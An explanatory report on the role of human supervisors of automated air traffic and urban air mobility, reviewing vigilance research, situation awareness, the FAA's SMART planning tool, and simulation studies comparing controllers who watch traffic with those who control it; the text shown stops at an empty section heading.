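# Human Supervisors of Highly Automated Air Traffic and Urban Air Mobility: Defining the Role and Keeping People Engaged

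## What a supervisor of automated air traffic does

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Human controllers do this from the ground, mostly with radar and radio, and software helps them by predicting conflicts and passing flight data between units. Engineers and aviation authorities are now working on systems in which software would also keep aircraft apart, beginning with small drones and then air taxis. People would then plan the traffic, monitor the software and override it when it failed.

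Engineers call this work supervisory control, and the person who does it is a supervisor. A supervisor may be a controller whose software resolves conflicts, a specialist at a company that runs traffic services for drones, or an employee of an air taxi operator who oversees several aircraft with no pilot on board. In each case, software makes the moment-to-moment decisions, and the supervisor has to notice when those decisions are wrong.

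### The controller's work today

Authorities divide the sky into sectors and put a controller, often with an assistant, in charge of each. The controller's main task is to keep aircraft safely separated. In US en route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, controllers normally keep two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Near airports, a horizontal minimum of three nautical miles is common. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum. It is usually much less serious than a near-collision because the minimum includes a wide safety margin, but it means the aircraft have used up some of that margin.

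Controllers also sequence traffic. When aircraft converge on an airport from several directions, the controller slows some and turns others until they form a line, leaving extra room behind heavy aircraft because their wake can destabilize smaller ones. When a flight reaches the edge of the sector, the controller hands it over to the next controller, who accepts it on the screen. The pilot changes radio frequency when instructed, and both controllers know throughout the handover who is responsible for the flight.

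The rest of the job is handling unplanned events, such as a thunderstorm across the arrival route, a failed radio, or a pilot who reads back the wrong altitude. Routine work helps controllers handle these events, because a controller who gave every aircraft its last instruction knows where each one is going and why. Controllers call this knowledge "the picture". When software gives the routine instructions instead, controllers no longer do the work that builds the picture.

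### The plan for air taxis and drones

Only one person can talk on a radio frequency at a time, which limits how many flights controllers can manage by voice. Urban air mobility (UAM), the use of aircraft to carry passengers and cargo in and around cities, could bring far more flights than that. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, proposed a way to manage these flights in its *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations*, revised in 2023. The main idea is that controllers stay out of routine flights.

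In outline, an operator under this scheme would send a plan of the aircraft's route and timing to a traffic service provider, a company or body that runs automated traffic services outside conventional air traffic control. The provider's software would compare the plan with those of other flights, which providers share over a common network. It would also check whether the destination vertiport, a small site with landing pads and usually chargers, will have a free pad. If two plans clashed, one operator would change its time or route before take-off. In the air, the aircraft would follow a corridor, a defined strip of airspace where operators and pilots, rather than controllers, keep aircraft apart using data from the providers.

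Controllers keep the authority to close a corridor, and they have to deal with any aircraft that leaves one and enters the airspace they control. An air taxi that enters their airspace outside the agreed procedures is therefore likely to be in trouble, and the controller will have had no part in its flight until then.

The FAA expects to reach highly automated air traffic in stages. Air taxis will first fly with a pilot on board under existing rules, much as helicopters do. Flight corridors will be added as traffic grows, and pilots will move to the ground after that. The organizations that have proposed job titles and duties for the people on the ground disagree on both.

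The corresponding scheme for drones is uncrewed traffic management (UTM), a set of largely automated services that plan and separate low-altitude flights. The European version is U-space, and EU rules for it have applied since January 2023. In a U-space area, a drone operator needs flight authorisation from a service provider, whose system checks the request against flights already authorised.

### Five functions of a supervisor

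The standard account of the supervisor's work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who began by studying people who operated remote manipulators over a communication delay. With a long delay, steering the arm by hand goes badly. It works better to give the machine a short goal, let it act and then look at the result. Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, in their review *Human-Automation Interaction* (2005), set out five functions for a person who works like this. A supervisor at a traffic service provider, on a day with storms in the forecast, might carry them out in this way:

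- **Planning.** Before the traffic builds up, the supervisor decides which routes to close if the wind passes a certain strength, and where the flights on them should go.
- **Instructing the automation.** The supervisor enters those limits and priorities, so that the software will apply them to each flight plan.
- **Monitoring.** Flights depart, and the supervisor watches for aircraft off their planned paths and for signs that the software is working from bad data.
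- **Intervening.** A wind sensor fails and the software keeps a dangerous route open. The supervisor closes the route by hand and sets a new goal for the flights already on it.
- **Learning.** Afterwards the supervisor works out why the failure took ten minutes to notice, and changes the plan for the next storm.

The five functions form loops. An intervention usually ends in a new instruction to the automation, and the supervisor uses what they learn in later plans. The functions also take very different amounts of time. On a quiet day, monitoring can fill nearly the whole shift, while interventions may come months apart. A job description that lists all five can therefore make the work sound more varied than the supervisor will find it.

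The list also helps readers interpret claims about "human oversight". Someone who approves a plan the evening before and someone who has thirty seconds to stop a bad clearance both oversee automation, but they need different information and training, and they will fail in different ways.

### Vigilance, situation awareness and being out of the loop

Three terms from psychology describe what can go wrong for a person who monitors.

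Vigilance is the capacity to stay ready for a signal that comes rarely and unpredictably. It tends to fall as the watch goes on, so people miss more of the rare events or take longer to respond to them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. For example, a controller might watch a sector in which software resolves every conflict. After forty uneventful minutes, one aircraft climbs past the level where it should have stopped. The controller may miss it or respond late, even though the screen clearly shows its altitude and the same controller would probably have caught it in the first five minutes.

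Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. In a 1995 paper, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter pilots, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen next. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing tracks, one flying steadily at 35,000 feet and the other climbing. A controller reaches the first level by reading both altitudes and headings, and the second by understanding that the climb will take one aircraft through the other's altitude close to the crossing point. The third level is predicting that the aircraft will be less than five miles apart in about four minutes, which lets the controller act in time. A supervisor can read every number on the screen correctly without making that prediction.

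A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process closely enough to detect a fault or take over well. For example, software might sequence the arrivals at a busy airport for an hour and then stop. The controller sees twelve aircraft in a line but does not know why the fourth is flying slowly or which already have permission to descend, and she has to work it out while they keep moving.

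These conditions can occur separately. The controller in the last example may have been fully alert and watching the screen for the whole hour. She had trouble because she made none of the decisions, so a remedy that only keeps people awake would not have helped her much.

### Bainbridge's irony

The best-known argument about such jobs comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over control from human operators. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including the cases the automation cannot handle, which tend to be the hard ones. But operators need practice to stay skilled at control, and the automation takes that practice away. After years of watching, an operator who was once expert may no longer be expert when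 an alarm requires them to take over.

Bainbridge also argued that when a plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more factors at once, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Likewise, if air traffic software rerouted forty drones in a second, a supervisor could see that no two of the new paths crossed, but could hardly tell whether the software had overlooked a better or safer set.

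She also pointed out that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand before the computer arrived. The next operators would not have had that practice. Air traffic control could likewise rely for a generation on controllers who have managed traffic manually. An air taxi company that hires ground staff with no background in control or flying would lack that experience from the start.

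One way to address this problem is for operators to practise in simulators, as airline pilots do. Bainbridge recommended this, along with regular spells of manual control, but cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set drills. The problem is no reason to think that automation makes traffic more dangerous overall, and software that prevents a thousand routine errors may be well worth one badly handled failure. But it does undermine a safety case that counts the supervisor as a dependable backup without specifying how the supervisor will get the necessary skill.

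### What SMART decides, as of December 2026

The most prominent new automation in US air traffic control is a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The FAA began limited use of it on 21 September 2026, for flights at the three large airports around Washington. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast congestion hours or days ahead, according to the AVweb news report *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026).

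SMART gives advice and does not control aircraft. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that the tool works in a planning layer beside existing systems and that controllers remain responsible for separation.

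Accounts differ on who can refuse the advice. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a newspaper description in which controllers may follow or ignore it. Later, more detailed reports give that choice to local managers. If those reports are right, SMART affects a controller at a radar screen mainly by changing the traffic that arrives. The people who supervise the tool are planners, who have time to think and no aircraft to separate, so their experience will provide little evidence about whether a controller could supervise software that keeps aircraft apart.

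Officials and the controllers' union have both said that people will stay in charge. At a dinner on 15 September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would give controllers information, such as routes around bad weather, and called its adoption "a slow roll into the airspace". Ryan (2026) notes in *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* that this described the initial use. In April, Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that "Humans will separate airplanes", and he welcomed a system that would help manage the airspace before the day begins (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*).

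The rollout has been faster than that phrase suggests. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the tool until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centers, but the announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. By the FAA's count, SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day across three major airports. Knowing how many recommendations the managers turned down, and why, would also help in judging their part in this.

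Other reactions were mixed. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, an early sceptic, said that a talk with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Critics said the $875 million programme would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). On 13 November, one of those problems, a communications failure, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause and pointed to ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Sources told CBS News that a network update had set off the crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

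### What flies, and who is on board

Drone delivery is the furthest along. Wing, a sister company of Google, has held an FAA air carrier certificate since 2019. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas. UTM services kept their drones apart, without a controller directing each flight.

No air taxi service sold tickets in the United States in 2026, and no air taxi has an FAA type certificate, the design approval required for routine commercial service. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes flights under a federal pilot programme for aircraft still awaiting certification. Beta Technologies' electric airplanes, which use runways, carried medical cargo. In Louisiana, the helicopter company Bristow operated the programme's first uncrewed flights, using an autonomous cargo aircraft built by Elroy Air.

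Two other projects come closer to the fleet supervisor's job. Joby Aviation flew a converted Cessna Caravan across the country while an operator on the ground monitored it, and the company says the safety pilot on board touched no controls on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew an automated Caravan in Albuquerque with its remote pilot in California, also with a safety pilot on board. These flights were strong trials of the aircraft but weaker trials of the people on the ground, who each had only one aircraft to watch and a pilot on board to catch what they missed.

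Joby and Archer Aviation both now aim to start passenger service in the United States in 2027, according to Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reports that Archer and Beta are already carrying passengers under FAA permits for demonstration flights. For Archer, this is hard to reconcile with the company's statement two weeks earlier, in which its chief executive said he intended to be the first passenger, in 2027. Joby's and Archer's aircraft have pilots. Wisk Aero wants to fly without pilots from the start, and in November it opened a vertiport in California to test its autonomous air taxi, as Comoglio (2026) reported in *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport*.

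China's aviation regulator certified a pilotless two-seater, EHang's EH216-S, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed two operators to carry paying passengers in it. *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* (Moran, 2026) reports that by July 2026 tickets were on sale in two Chinese cities for sightseeing flights in pilotless two-seaters, but not yet for trips across town. Nobody on board these flights can take the controls, so any human intervention has to come from the ground.

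## Predicting how well a supervisor will notice a fault

A person on the ground can help a pilotless aircraft only after noticing that something is wrong with it. Psychologists have studied this kind of noticing since the 1940s, mostly with tasks much simpler than air traffic. Their results give a designer a fair idea of which faults a supervisor will tend to miss, but are less useful for predicting how many, because the numbers vary a good deal from task to task and researchers still disagree about the cause.

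### From the clock test to the radar screen

The psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long British airborne radar operators could usefully keep watch. His clock test, published in 1948, reduced this job to watching a pointer. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes how the pointer moved round a plain white face one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

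Mackworth's participants missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each half hour after that. A break restored their performance completely. They also improved sharply after a telephone call an hour into the watch urged them to try harder, although having to wait for the call lowered their performance overall. Warning people to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), reports that feedback on how people were doing reduced or removed the decline in performance.

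In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone ran an experiment closer to air traffic control, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes in detail. Students sat at a console much like a controller's and watched 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours. Nine things went wrong in each half hour. Three times, an aircraft's altitude reading changed to "XXX", as if the radio that reports altitude had failed. The other six times, two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, flying either towards each other or apart.

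The students caught every "XXX", in about nine seconds on average, and hardly slowed down over the two hours. But they missed about 4% of the matching altitudes in the first hour and 13% in the second, and the time they took to spot one rose from about 19 seconds to 28. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would close by more than two nautical miles in those extra nine seconds, and the required separation is five.

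An "XXX" is recognizable as a fault on its own, but to find two matching altitudes, the students had to read one label, remember it and compare it with others. Detecting faults that require this kind of comparison seems more prone to the vigilance decrement. A display can remove some of the need to compare. For example, if it shows each aircraft's cleared altitude beside its actual one and marks any difference, the supervisor doesn't have to remember the clearance.

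Experienced operators can still show some decrement. Pigeau and colleagues tested 16 of them at working consoles of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, by mixing simulated aircraft into the live traffic. Over the watch, the operators became slower at identifying aircraft without transponders, a task that placed a load on memory. But they slowed only on the night shift and with one sector size, so the effect was much less general than laboratory results suggest.

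### Reluctant, less sensitive or not looking

A supervisor who reports fewer faults late in a shift may have stopped seeing them, or may see them but hesitate to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, gives a way to distinguish these two causes.

Suppose a supervisor watches a stream of aircraft in a test. Some have left their cleared paths, and many others only look odd for a moment because of wind or a jumpy radar return. The supervisor forms an impression of how wrong each aircraft looks. Signal detection theory treats these impressions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless aircraft and one, centered at a higher value, for faulty ones. The supervisor reports any aircraft that looks worse than a personal cutoff, called the criterion. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and reporting a harmless aircraft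 is a false alarm.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A supervisor who starts the watch with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. Later the hit rate falls to 0.70. What that fall means depends on the false alarms.

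| Supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.6 |
| Later, less sensitive | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Later, not looking 22% of the time | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.9 |

The reluctant supervisor can still tell faulty aircraft from harmless ones as well as before, but wants stronger evidence before reporting a fault. Training, feedback and a manager who does not punish false alarms can all reduce this reluctance. The National Research Council reports that training shifts how much evidence people require in the right direction, and reduces the fall in detections without eliminating it. It also cites a 1981 study by Bisseret in which expert controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction when they saw a possible conflict. Bisseret thought the trainees held back because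 they were less sure of themselves.

Encouraging the less sensitive supervisor to speak up would produce more hits but also more false alarms. This person needs an easier task, with clearer signals, fewer events a minute, less to remember or a shorter watch.

A supervisor who is not looking at the display reacts to neither faulty nor harmless aircraft, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate both fall. In the data, this looks like a loss of sensitivity combined with some reluctance to report faults, and Klein and Feltmate warn that researchers would find it hard to tell the difference. A clearer display does little for someone looking elsewhere. Breaks would help more, as would an alert strong enough to draw their eyes back.

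Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity with a different task. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that the change in criterion almost always accounted for at least part of the decrement, and that when sensitivity fell measurably, it fell by about 20%. In 1995, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions pooled from 42 studies. The average fall was 0.71 on a standardized scale, a fairly large effect.

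Opinion has since moved partly back towards the criterion. The 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that attributes much of the decrement to a shift in people's willingness to respond. The older findings are hard to rely on because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*, common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate d′ reliably. If a supervisor raises one false alarm in the first hour and none in the second, the formula gives an infinite d′ for the second hour, and the researcher has to choose a correction that partly determines the result. A test meant to diagnose a real supervisor's misses therefore needs plenty of harmless oddities that could trigger false alarms.

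### Watching automation that rarely fails

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves, but a supervisor of automated traffic relies on software to find most of them and has to catch the few it gets wrong. Psychologists call it complacency when people check automation less than its actual reliability warrants.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about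 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from how people divided their attention between automation that seemed to be working and other tasks that visibly needed doing. The National Research Council cites further experiments by this group, including Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), as evidence that people with several tasks catch fewer failures when automation runs one of the tasks than when they run it by hand.

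Real traffic software should fail far less often than the routine in that simulation. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes. It missed one target, which only 34% of participants noticed, and raised one false alarm, which 67% noticed. Participants who overlooked the failures ended up trusting the automation more, understandably, since as far as they knew it had been perfect. A supervisor's confidence in a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is reliable.

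An earlier experiment, reported in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), found a similar gap between the two kinds of mistake. In it, 96 people watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when their workload was high. A false alarm gives the supervisor something to check, whereas a miss leaves the screen looking normal. In air traffic, the more dangerous mistake is the miss, a conflict the software never flagged.

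Eye tracking in the same experiment showed that people looked at the three displays about equally, however reliable each one was. A supervisor who receives data from several traffic services may likewise fail to pay extra attention to a poor one. Experience does not reliably fix this. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

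People can also gradually stop using good advice. At the University of Central Florida, 131 students oversaw four simulated drones for two hours. Software suggested an answer for each image the drones sent back, and the student confirmed or changed it. The software was right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. On the harder task, telling friendly tanks from very similar enemy ones, students with the less reliable software kept up their accuracy for about 45 minutes. Their accuracy then declined for an hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the map showed the drones nearing the end of their routes.

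On the tank task, the students agreed with the software less and less, even when it was right 87% of the time. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. The students may have stopped weighing its advice because doing so had become one more chore. The timing is useful for planning trials, because a half-hour test would have ended before the main decline began.

### Effort, boredom and wandering thoughts

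The American psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that watching is hard work because attention draws on limited mental resources, and continuous watching uses them up faster than they recover. People rate vigilance tasks as about as demanding as problem solving. In one of Warm's experiments, participants watching a simulated air traffic display found the work easier when they had advance notice of a conflict. The notice left them less to do, so the work should have felt harder if boredom had caused the strain.

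But this account does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call or the students' late recovery in the drone experiment. A depleted supply should not refill because a telephone rings or because the task is nearly over. Warm's supporters can reply that a burst of motivation lets people make better use of what remains. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since the theory could then explain both a recovery and the lack of one. The students also rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, which is low for a task that is supposed to exhaust people.

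Peter Hancock, another psychologist, argued in 2013 that the laboratory display itself causes much of the decrement, because it is dull and takes away any sense of control over events. A real job need not have either feature. If he is right, designers can prevent much of the decrement by giving the watcher something active to do, as Pop and colleagues tried with simulated air traffic in 2012.

Other researchers explain declining performance mainly by mind-wandering. Thomson, Besner and Smilek have suggested that people turn to their own concerns when watching seems to offer little return. Fraulini (2017) objected in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that they had overlooked important findings from 70 years of research and used "task engagement" in an unusual sense. A recent editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, describes direct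 evidence that unrelated thoughts become more frequent as performance declines. This fits the mind-wandering explanation, but tiredness could also cause both.

*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) is the most useful study for judging real work. It observed 16 Boeing 747 pilots in an airliner simulator as they monitored while a colleague flew. The monitoring pilot had to call out each assigned altitude as the aircraft approached it. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), but they did not get worse as the flight went on. The flight segments averaged only about 16 minutes, so the study cannot rule out a decline over a longer watch.

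Interruptions caused many of the missed callouts. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. Casner and Schooler also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight. Many of these thoughts were harmless because, during the approach, the pilots mostly let their minds wander between altitude assignments, when they had no callout to make. Earlier in the descent, such gaps were rare, but the pilots' minds still wandered and they missed more callouts.

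One comparison from this study supports Hancock's point about control. When the automation was flying the aircraft, both pilots were in effect watching it, but the pilot formally in charge of the flying reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the monitoring pilot. The two roles involved similar amounts of activity, so being responsible for the flight may itself have helped hold the pilot's attention. This suggests that how a company defines a fleet supervisor's job could affect their attention even if the screen stays the same.

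The interruptions also make it harder to relieve boredom with extra work. Supervisors with no other duties may stop paying attention, but giving them several may mean they are busy with another task when a fault appears.

### Controllers' errors in light traffic

Controllers in 1997 worked at most two hours at a position before a break, and the National Research Council found no evidence of a significant vigilance decrement within that limit. Those controllers were talking to pilots and giving instructions the whole time, so the finding is weak evidence about a job that consists mainly of watching.

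Incident records suggest that quiet periods are also risky. In Canada, Stager and colleagues found that errors were more associated with low to moderate workload than with high workload. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board examined 217 incidents in 1990 and attributed 60% of the system errors to controllers' planning, judgement or attention. It also found that most operational errors occurred when traffic was not complex. Rodgers reported similar results for US controllers. However, Endsley and Rodgers found in 1996 that errors appeared to rise with workload, at least when workload was high.

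A count of errors is not enough to measure risk or decide staffing unless the analyst also knows the exposure, meaning how much time controllers spent in each kind of traffic. Suppose 60 of 100 errors happen in light traffic. If controllers spend 80% of their hours in light traffic, an hour of heavy traffic is nearly three times as risky as one of light traffic. If they spend only 40% of their hours in light traffic, an hour of light traffic is more than twice as risky as one of heavy traffic.

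Counts by time at the position have this weakness too. Of 265 Canadian irregularities, about 40% happened in the controller's first 30 minutes at the position and 70% in the first hour. A vigilance decrement would produce the opposite pattern. Perhaps controllers make more mistakes while building up a mental picture of the traffic, although Stager and Hameluck, who analysed the data, found no direct support for this. Also, if many controllers left the position after an hour, fewer were still there to make errors later. Traffic varies over a shift too, which could skew the figures in either direction.

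Experiments that vary the traffic directly avoid the exposure problem. In *Monotony in Air Traffic Control*, Straussberger (2006) had 24 controllers work simulated 45-minute sessions. Repetitive traffic made them sleepier and lowered their heart rates, especially when traffic was also light at the start, and they tended to take longer to resolve an unexpected conflict. Straussberger then studied ten controllers at work in a European centre. They reported less motivation and poorer concentration in repetitive traffic but did not show the same physical slowing. She attributed this difference to what they did to keep themselves active.

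Busy traffic can be repetitive too. Software that spaces arrivals evenly would make one half hour look much like the next, and a supervisor could find the traffic monotonous even when the screen is full.

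## Preparing for the moment a supervisor must take over

After noticing a fault, the supervisor has to work out which aircraft are involved, where they are going, what the software has already told them to do and what it would be safe to change. This takes time because the supervisor has not built the mental picture of the traffic that controllers form by giving instructions. Anyone designing the job therefore needs to estimate how long a takeover takes and how much time the traffic allows for it.

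### How watching weakens the picture

People are bad at remembering things that keep changing. *The Effect of Active and Passive Control* (Rantanen, 1993) reviews Yntema's 1963 experiments, in which participants had to keep track of objects whose properties changed repeatedly. They made mistakes with only two or three objects. Controllers manage many more aircraft than that. Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, suggested that they can do this because controllers, by handling the flights, produce much of the information they have to remember.

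Memory experiments support the same conclusion. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, cite work from the 1970s in which people remembered what they had done themselves better than what someone else had done for them.

However, when Vortac, Albright and their colleagues took away the paper flight strips on which controllers write down each clearance, in experiments in the 1990s, the controllers understood the traffic as well as before or even better, apparently because they had less work. Perhaps writing down a clearance matters much less than deciding on it. If so, software could do a lot of the clerical work without weakening controllers' grasp of the traffic, and the risk would come from software that makes the decisions.

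### Simulations with working controllers

In the 1990s the US aviation industry was planning "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would mostly watch. Several research groups tested how this would affect controllers.

*Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) reports a simulation in which ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre in Florida handled traffic at four levels of pilot freedom. Pilots flew normal routes, flew direct routes but asked before changing course, changed course after announcing it, or changed course without announcing it. The researchers paused each run four times and blanked the screen, then had the controllers mark the aircraft on a map and answer questions about them.

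When pilots could change course without permission, controllers placed fewer aircraft correctly. Under all three kinds of free flight, they were worse at naming the sector each aircraft would enter next. Seven of the 13 losses of separation occurred in the 20 runs with unannounced changes, and the other six occurred in the remaining 60 runs. With so few controllers and errors, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

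Willems and Truitt compared watching and controlling more directly. Sixteen controllers from 12 US centres each worked four half-hour sessions, two controlling traffic and two watching it. An aircraft entered the sector about every two minutes in the light sessions and about every minute in the busy ones. A researcher rang six times a session with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answer. The radar screen stayed on, so the time showed how quickly a controller could find the information, whether or not they remembered it.

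Controllers took about three seconds to answer questions about current traffic, except when they were watching busy traffic rather than controlling it, which raised the time to 6.2 seconds. Questions about future traffic took about four seconds in every condition. At the end of each session, the controllers matched aircraft labels to positions on the screen. In light traffic, they got 64% right after controlling and 52% after watching. In busy traffic, they got 43% and 37% right.

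Willems and Truitt also tracked the controllers' eyes. The number and length of their fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail, hardly changed overall. In busy traffic, however, controllers who were only watching moved their eyes between types of object in a more predictable sequence than active controllers did. The researchers suspected that events on the screen were drawing the watchers' eyes, whereas active controllers looked for whatever their plan required. The report's results section gives longer fixations on individual objects during watching, but its discussion gives shorter ones, so the report provides no basis for using fixation length to detect a supervisor who is out of the loop.

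The controllers rated their overall awareness about the same after watching as after controlling. In the Jacksonville experiment, controllers also rated their own performance equally well however much freedom pilots had, but expert observers rated them lower when pilots could change course on their own authority. Asking supervisors whether they feel ready to take over is therefore a poor way to check whether they are.

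In *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001), 18 controllers either controlled traffic or only watched it, at moderate and high density. Both watching and dense traffic made them worse at detecting conflicts. According to an unsigned summary of the experiment, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, controllers in dense traffic flagged conflicts 117.5 seconds later when watching than when controlling, but watching caused no delay in moderate traffic. It also reports that they missed about 65% of conflicts in dense traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, and that watching made no significant difference to either figure. The summary lists 14 controllers, but the paper's abstract lists 18, so these figures need checking against the paper before being used in a safety case.

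In both experiments that separated light from busy traffic, the disadvantage of watching appeared mainly in busy traffic, so a trial in light traffic could easily have missed it.

### Where the results disagree

Workload results differed across the three simulations. Willems and Truitt's controllers rated their workload much lower when watching than when controlling (3.0 against 6.4 out of 10 in busy traffic). Endsley and colleagues found that workload rose with free flight, at least in the ratings controllers gave after each run. According to the summary of Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, workload did not differ significantly between watching and controlling.

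The tasks probably explain much of this. Willems and Truitt showed their watchers a recording of traffic that an expert had already controlled, so the watchers had no conflicts to resolve. The Jacksonville controllers still had to step in when needed, and any aircraft might turn without warning. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active controllers found the traffic easier to monitor but had the extra work of resolving conflicts, and that the two effects cancelled out.

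Predictability may also explain why the Jacksonville controllers got worse at foreseeing what aircraft would do, while those who watched traffic in Willems and Truitt's study were no slower to answer questions about the future. The recorded traffic they watched was orderly. Automated traffic could resemble either case, depending on whether the supervisor can see what the software will do next.

None of these three experiments simulated automation that separates aircraft. Either pilots were free to maneuver, or controllers watched a recording. People may trust software differently from how they trust pilots, and its failures may look different. Two other projects did use automation, but it only advised the controller.

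*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) reports a study for the FAA that tested 16 controllers with three sets of equipment: paper strips, electronic strips that flagged conflicts, and a fuller tool that predicted conflicts and let controllers try out a solution before using it. The controllers still controlled traffic themselves. More automation lowered their situation awareness and raised their workload, although the report's abstract and executive summary differ on which level of automation reduced awareness most. The assistant controllers also looked less at the radar and more at the tool.

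Yet where the expert observers saw any difference in performance, they preferred the more automated conditions. Controllers can evidently do good work with a weaker picture of the traffic as long as the tool works, but the danger comes when it stops working. *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (Metzger, 2001) reports simulations in which a conflict detection aid helped professional controllers and reduced their workload while it was reliable. Once it became unreliable, they detected conflicts better without it.

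| Experiment | What changed for the controller | Awareness or detection | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and colleagues | Pilots chose routes, with no new automation | Fewer aircraft known, next sector harder to name | Higher in ratings after each run |
| Willems and Truitt | Controllers watched recorded traffic | Slower answers about current traffic, when busy | Lower |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Controllers watched for conflicts under free flight | Later detection in dense traffic | No significant change |
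| Willems and Heiney | Software flagged conflicts and tested solutions | Lower awareness | Higher |

### A takeover time budget

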